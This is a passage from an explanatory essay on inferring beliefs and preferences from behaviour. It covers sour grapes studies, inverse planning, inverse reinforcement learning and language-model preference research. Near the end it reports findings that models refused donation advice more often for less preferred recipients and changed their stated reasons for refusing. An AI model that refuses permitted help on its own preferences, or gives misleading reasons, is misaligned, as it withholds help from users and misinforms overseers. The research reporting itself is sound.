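Hou and colleagues conclude that failure raises expected happiness when little is at stake and lowers it when the result threatens people's self-image. The first claim is doubtful, because the gap for the fun test is only 0.2 points and feedback had no significant relationship with people's predictions in that condition. This looks like no sour grapes effect rather than the opposite effect.

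The gap for the intelligence test is about 1.1 points, but it may owe more to success raising people's predictions than to failure lowering them. People who had failed predicted almost the same happiness whether the test was fun or serious, while those who had succeeded predicted more when it was serious. The paper also reports some test statistics that are far too large for the differences it gives, so its averages are more reliable than its claims of significance. The Norwegian and American experiments are better evidence that failure itself distorts people's predictions, because those who had failed turned out to be happier than they had expected.

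Cognitive dissonance theory can't settle the question either. In *When replication fails*, Sleegers et al. (2024) discuss their failure to replicate one of the theory's major experiments (not the free-choice experiment). They agree with their critics that this doesn't disprove the theory. But it means the case for sour grapes has to rest on experiments about unattainable things rather than on the theory's reputation.

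These experiments suggest that people devalue an unlikely outcome mainly when it matters to them, and especially when failing would reflect on their abilities. The people with a strong motivation to achieve are a puzzle, since a test presumably mattered more to them than to most. They may have taken a bad practice score as a reason to work harder, and so never thought a top score was out of reach. Asking them to estimate their chances would test this explanation.

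### Hearing "I never wanted it"

Suppose a law firm rejected a woman last week, and she tells an interviewer that she never wanted the job. He has good reason to be sceptical, because the rejection is recent and reflects on her ability. But the experiments with practice tests measured how people expected to feel in future, not what they remembered wanting, so at most they suggest that she now underestimates how much she would enjoy the job. To judge whether she never wanted it, the interviewer needs evidence from before the rejection, such as how much effort she put into her application.

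Suppose 90 percent of applicants who never wanted the job would say so, and 40 percent of rejected applicants who did want it would say the same. If the interviewer initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that she had wanted the job, her remark should lower that to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9), or 31 percent. Before the firm's decision, perhaps only 10 percent of those who wanted the job would have denied it, so the same remark made then would have lowered the chance to 10 percent.

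Asking how happy she would be if the firm changed its mind has limited use, because people got this kind of prediction wrong after a bad practice test. Asking whether she would accept the job would be better, since someone can expect little joy from a job and still take it. Seeing whether she accepts a real offer would be better still.

The interviewer's intuitions may mislead him too. *How Current Failures Affect Evaluations of Future Goals* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) mentions a survey by Sjåstad's team in which 100 outsiders predicted that other people would be happier if they went from a poor result to an excellent one than if they did well throughout. An interviewer who thinks like this will expect a rejected applicant to value the job even more, and may take a lukewarm answer as proof that she didn't care.

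He should be equally careful with the applicant who got the job and says she always wanted it. In the handgrip experiments, people valued foods more after trying for them, and even more if they succeeded. If he interviews both women only after the firm has decided, he will probably overestimate how differently they felt when they applied.

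## Inferring beliefs and preferences together from observed behaviour

Sometimes an observer can only watch. A biologist following a wild fox can't ask him how likely he thinks he is to reach the grapes, and the landowner may not let her touch the vine. She can still infer his beliefs and preferences from what he does. She first describes how beliefs and preferences would produce behaviour, then works out which combinations would have made the observed behaviour likely.

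Suppose the fox either wants the grapes (v = 10) or hardly cares about them (v = 1), and thinks he either probably can reach them (p = 0.9) or probably can't (p = 0.1). Jumping takes effort worth 2 on the same scale as v, so by the rule for when an agent tries, only a fox who wants the grapes and thinks he can reach them should jump. Foxes make mistakes, so the biologist assumes each kind of fox follows the rule nine times in ten. Before watching, she considers the four combinations of desire and belief equally likely.

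| Wants the grapes? | Thinks he can reach them? | Chance before | How often such a fox walks away | Chance after he walks away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| Yes | No | 25% | 90% | 32% |
| No | Yes | 25% | 90% | 32% |
| No | No | 25% | 90% | 32% |

She uses Bayes' rule to get the last column. She multiplies each starting chance by how often such a fox walks away, then divides each result by the total for all four rows. The chance that he wants the grapes falls from 50 to 36 percent.

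His belief and his wish are now linked. If she later finds out that he thought the grapes were within reach, the chance that he wants them drops to 10 percent. If she finds out that he thought they were out of reach, it returns to the original 50 percent, because a fox who believed that would probably have left whether he wanted them or not.

She can learn more from the fox's other behaviour than from his refusal. Suppose that before leaving, he walked round the tree, looking up. This takes effort and makes sense mainly for a fox who hopes to find a lower bunch, so perhaps 70 percent of foxes who want grapes but can't reach this bunch would do it, and 10 percent of the other kinds. When she adds this to the calculation, the chance that he wants the grapes rises to 78 percent.

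### A student looking for lunch

*Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) proposed a model in which people interpret each other's actions in roughly this way. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to beliefs and tested it with short animations.

In one scenario, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, visit the campus, but it has only two parking spaces. He can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far space. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats at the Korean one.

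People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. But he never had a chance to choose or refuse Mexican food that day, so if we compared only what he took with what was on offer, we would learn just that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese.

The model leads to the same conclusion. It assigns the student a liking for each truck, a set of beliefs about the far space and a small penalty for every step. He sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs and usually takes the step that looks best. Walking past the Korean truck is worth the effort only if he hopes for something better, and turning back shows that the Lebanese truck wasn't what he was hoping for. If he had gone straight to the Korean truck, the inference would have been much less certain, since he might have loved Korean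 food or expected nothing better round the corner.

In 73 such scenarios, sixteen people rated what the student liked and what he had believed. The table shows how closely their average ratings correlated with the full model and three simpler ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Model | Ratings of what he likes | Ratings of what he believed |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
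| Assumes his beliefs are correct | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Assumes walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only cues such as which truck he walks towards | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model that assumes a student's beliefs are correct can't explain well why he goes to look for a truck that isn't there. This makes it worse at inferring both what he likes and what he believed.

The full model's figure for likings slightly overstates how well it predicted people's ratings, because those ratings hardly varied within each of the seven basic types of scenario, and the small differences that remained had no clear relation to the model's predictions. The study also tests only whether people reason like the model, not whether either is right, since the "student" was a triangle following a path that the researchers had drawn. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may treat others as rational in situations where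 those others aren't.

The task was also unusually simple, because the student could believe only three things about the far space. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* describes the model as successful at least in constrained environments with a limited set of possible desires and beliefs. A real fox might think that the grapes are unripe, that a dog is asleep behind the wall or that another fox owns the vine, and an observer can't give weight to a belief she hasn't thought of.

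In a second experiment, 176 people were told what a walker liked and had to work out from his path where three food carts stood. Their answers again correlated closely with the full model's (r = 0.91). So a refusal can also be evidence about the option refused. If we know that a fox loves ripe grapes and has just sniffed these, his walking away suggests they are bad.

### What a choice shows about the options passed over

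*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) studies an easier case, in which the chooser knows all the options and can have any of them, so the observer has to infer only her preferences. If Alice orders the only boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich, she may love aubergine, but if that box is also the only one with a cookie, she may just have wanted the cookie.

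In the model, an option's value is the sum of the values of its items, and people usually, but not always, choose the option with the highest total. In a simplified example, each item is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, and before she chooses, the chance that it is worth 2 is 40 percent.

| What she chose | What she passed over | Chance that X is worth 2 to her |
|---|---|---|
| X and A | X and B | 40% |
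| X and A | B | 45% |
| X | A | 51% |
| X | A and B, offered separately | 56% |

The first choice is no evidence of whether she likes X, because she would have got X either way. The evidence that she likes X is strongest in the last row, where she chose it over two alternatives.

In the same model, when she takes X instead of A, the chance that A is worth 2 to her falls from 40 to 29 percent. When B is also available, it falls only to 32 percent, because with more options she is more likely to pass over any one of them, however much she values it. Similarly, when someone chooses one job out of twenty, we learn very little about how much they value any particular job they turned down.

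Jern and colleagues had 85 students rank 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked item X. For half the students the items were sweets, and for the rest they were electric shocks, so "liking" meant tolerating. The model's rankings correlated with the students' average rankings at 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. However, for 21 of the 39 students analysed in the shocks group, a rule based on a single feature of the choice described their rankings better than the model did, so many of them may have used a shortcut.

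Another version of the model used only the probability of each choice if X were the chooser's favourite, and left out the probability of the same choice if X were not. Its rankings for sweets correlated negatively with the students' (−0.51). An observer makes the same mistake if he concludes that a fox who walks away from grapes dislikes them, without considering how often foxes who like grapes also walk away.

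### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists use this kind of reasoning to teach machines what people want. In *reinforcement learning*, a designer supplies a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. Designers often get this function wrong. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program instead starts with observed behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A machine that has learned what a driver is trying to achieve may cope with an unfamiliar road better than one that copies his steering.

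According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), early methods for inferring preferences from behaviour assumed that people behave optimally, and looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later methods assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they can choose anything but are much more likely to choose options of higher value.

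Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour leaves some doubt about its rewards. Doubling every reward doesn't change what the agent should do, but this ambiguity is harmless because the agent's ranking of outcomes also stays the same. A more serious problem is that many different reward functions can explain what an agent does in one environment. An observer can solve this by watching a rational agent in enough different environments, as a tester learns more about the fox by moving the vine.

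Treating mistakes as random noise works poorly when they come from false beliefs, though, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many observations, while someone with a false belief makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the vine is low, but the fox has missed so often that he still thinks he can't reach the grapes. An observer who assumes the fox knows his real chances will use only the rows of the first table in which the fox thinks he can reach them.

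| Times he has walked away | Chance he wants grapes, if the observer assumes his belief is correct | Chance he wants grapes, if the observer allows for a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 36% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 34% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 33% |

More data makes the first observer more confident in a wrong answer. The second observer never learns whether the fox wants the grapes, but she is aware that she doesn't know.

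### False beliefs and weak wills

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that allows for false beliefs and poor self-control. Their agents walk around a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain.

In one episode, an agent takes a long route to the café that passes a closed noodle shop. The detour suggests that she likes noodles if she thought the shop was open. But if she knew it was closed, she would be equally likely to take this route whether or not she likes noodles, so we can't infer from it whether she does. Forty people wrote their own explanations of this episode, and many said that the agent must have thought the noodle shop was open.

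Evans and colleagues model poor self-control with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward's appeal falls steeply at first as it moves into the future, and then more slowly. In the simplest version, an agent divides a reward's value by 1 plus the delay. Such an agent would take 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, but would prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30.

Suppose a meal at the café is worth 10 to Alice and a doughnut is worth 6, and she discounts each by dividing its value by one plus the number of minutes away it is. When she sets out, the doughnut shop is four minutes away and the café seven. The discounted value of the doughnut is 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 and that of the café meal is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25, so she heads for the café. Her route passes the doughnut shop, where the doughnut is worth the full 6 and the café meal, still three minutes away, only 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, so she goes in and has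 a doughnut. Beth has the same tastes but knows she would give in if she passed the shop, so she takes a longer road that avoids it.

Alice never reaches the café, though she thinks it is open and knows she can walk there. A low p can't explain this, and an observer who knew nothing about temptation would conclude that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues gave their model three episodes in which the same agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The model assigned a 59 percent probability to the agent preferring the café, and 54 percent of the 50 people who saw the same episodes thought the agent did. Both figures are close to an even split, which suggests that choosing doughnuts two times out of three isn't enough to show which the agent prefers.

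Alice wanted to go to the café when she set out, but at the counter she wanted the doughnut more. Evans and colleagues take her true preference to be the one without discounting, which seems right for a smoker who wishes he could quit. But her behaviour doesn't show that her plans should count for more than her appetite, and someone else could describe her as a doughnut lover who makes unrealistic plans.

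### When the agent may be irrational in any way at all

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this problem remains even when an observer knows what an agent would do in every possible situation. The observer tries to split the agent's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the agent wants, and a *planner*, which describes how it turns wants into actions, including all its mistakes. Any reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

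For example, at least four descriptions fit a fox who leaves grapes on a high vine and eats them from a low one.

| What he wants | How he turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| Grapes, if they don't take too much effort | Fairly sensibly |
| To avoid grapes and waste effort | By always doing the opposite of what he should |
| Nothing | By fixed habits that ignore his wants |
| To do exactly what he does at each moment | By taking whatever is most rewarding right now |

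All four predict the same behaviour under every vine, so no experiment with vines can separate them. Hausman used the investor to argue that suitable beliefs can reconcile any choices with any preferences. Here even a fox with known, correct beliefs could want anything, because we don't know how he acts on those beliefs.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would print the explanation. The second description of the fox is the first with both parts reversed, which adds almost nothing to the program. The last two descriptions are among the simplest possible, since they need little more than a list of what the fox does. So we can't use simplicity to decide whether the fox loves grapes or hates them, and choosing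 the simplest description may leave us with one that nobody would take seriously.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic description of a person would be far more complicated than these. It would have to record, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. They offer this part as a conjecture, and the problem of the reversed fox doesn't depend on it. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a reasonable one.

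The computer scientist Stuart Russell has questioned whether the result matters in practice. He argues that it would be ridiculous to suggest that Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agrees about Kasparov, but says that he has tried to lose at chess to his young daughter and sometimes won by accident. We interpret the two cases differently because we know that Kasparov was playing for prize money and that parents sometimes let their children win, which we couldn't learn from the moves alone.

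Armstrong and Mindermann call such background knowledge *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. With enough of them, behaviour becomes informative again. For example, the biologist assumed that foxes follow the rule nine times in ten, which rules out a fox that always does the opposite of what it should. Baker and colleagues assumed that walkers don't waste steps.

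An observer must make some assumptions to learn what a person wants, but it is hard to know how strong they should be. If she assumes that his beliefs are correct, for example, she mistakes his ignorance for dislike. One method that Armstrong and Mindermann consider promising starts by treating the person as noisily rational, then adjusts that model to fit his repeated mistakes. Armstrong has also suggested getting the assumptions from language models, which are trained on a great deal of human writing about motives. When he gave GPT-3, an early language model, a description of Kasparov's match, its output was that Kasparov wanted to win. When he changed the opponent to Kasparov's daughter, the output was that Kasparov probably cared more about encouraging her.

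### Language models as the agents observed

Researchers now apply these methods to language models. A model is convenient to study because a researcher can ask about its beliefs in one conversation and get its decision in another, so neither answer influences the other. Asking a person about her beliefs may change what she then does.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical decisions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They gave models details of a patient and had them diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They separately asked the models for the probability that the patient was ill. From many such cases, they estimated how much weight each model gave to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral, relative to one another.

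Deferring is a kind of refusal, and like other refusals it can reflect either beliefs or preferences. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral, and a model estimates the chance of illness at 0.3. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling the illness out and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing it, so the model should defer. It should diagnose the illness if the estimated chance rises to 0.6, which lowers the expected penalty for diagnosing to 0.4, or if the penalty for deferring rises to 0.8. Someone who sees only the deferral can't tell whether the model was unusually uncertain or had a low penalty for deferring.

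Yamin and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-5, and found that the models' decisions were fairly, but not perfectly, consistent with their stated probabilities and estimated costs. All three had trouble describing the costs that explained their decisions and adopting different costs when told to, though newer models may do better. Measuring the probability separately removes the need to assume that a model's beliefs match the true odds. It doesn't guarantee that the model acts on the probability it reports, although the main results changed little when the team asked for probabilities in other ways.

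In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked whether models act on the preferences they state. They had five models compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs, then tested in separate conversations whether the resulting rankings predicted the models' behaviour. They never told the models to act on their preferences.

| Behaviour | Relation to stated preferences |
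|---|---|
| Advice on which of two recipients to support | Very strong in all five models (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) |
| Refusing to give such advice | More refusals for less preferred recipients in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Accuracy on reading questions, with a donation for correct answers | Slightly better for preferred recipients in two models, worse in one, no clear relation in two |
| Longer tasks that take several steps | No evidence of a relation |

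Because the conversations were separate, a model could not have been repeating an answer it had given a moment earlier. To check that the rankings weren't arbitrary, Slama and colleagues also had the models rank the recipients alphabetically. The models did this almost perfectly, and the alphabetical rankings were unrelated to their preferences.

The tests of advice, refusals and reading don't measure what the models believed about the recipients. A model may rank one charity above another because it expects that charity to do more good with the money, which is a belief about its quality. A researcher could test this by telling the model that the preferred charity had wasted its last donation and seeing whether the ranking changed. Beliefs could also explain the weak results for reading. A model that treats the prize as fictional has no reason to try harder, however much it favours the recipient.

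The models' reasons for refusing also varied. Three of the five nearly always said the choice was personal when they refused to advise on their most preferred recipients. For their least preferred recipients, they gave this reason only 51 to 61 percent of the time, and they said more often than before that they had to stay neutral. So a model's stated reason for refusing may depend partly on what it is refusing, as a person's excuse can.

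Slama and colleagues repeated each question up to 100 times until the model gave a usable answer. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that forcing an answer can affect the result. They used general questions to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, and compared these rankings with the values the models favoured in specific dilemmas. When models had to pick a side in both the questions and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely. When they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the general questions, the correlation rose for many models, including from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one large model, Llama 3.1 405B. When they could give these answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few definite choices were left to compare.

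Mahajan and colleagues had to leave the neutral answers out of their rankings to rank anything. But "equal preference" and "depends" mean different things. A model that answers "depends" may have a firm preference that depends on a fact missing from the dilemma, such as whether anyone would be hurt. Adding that fact and asking again would show whether the model has such a preference.
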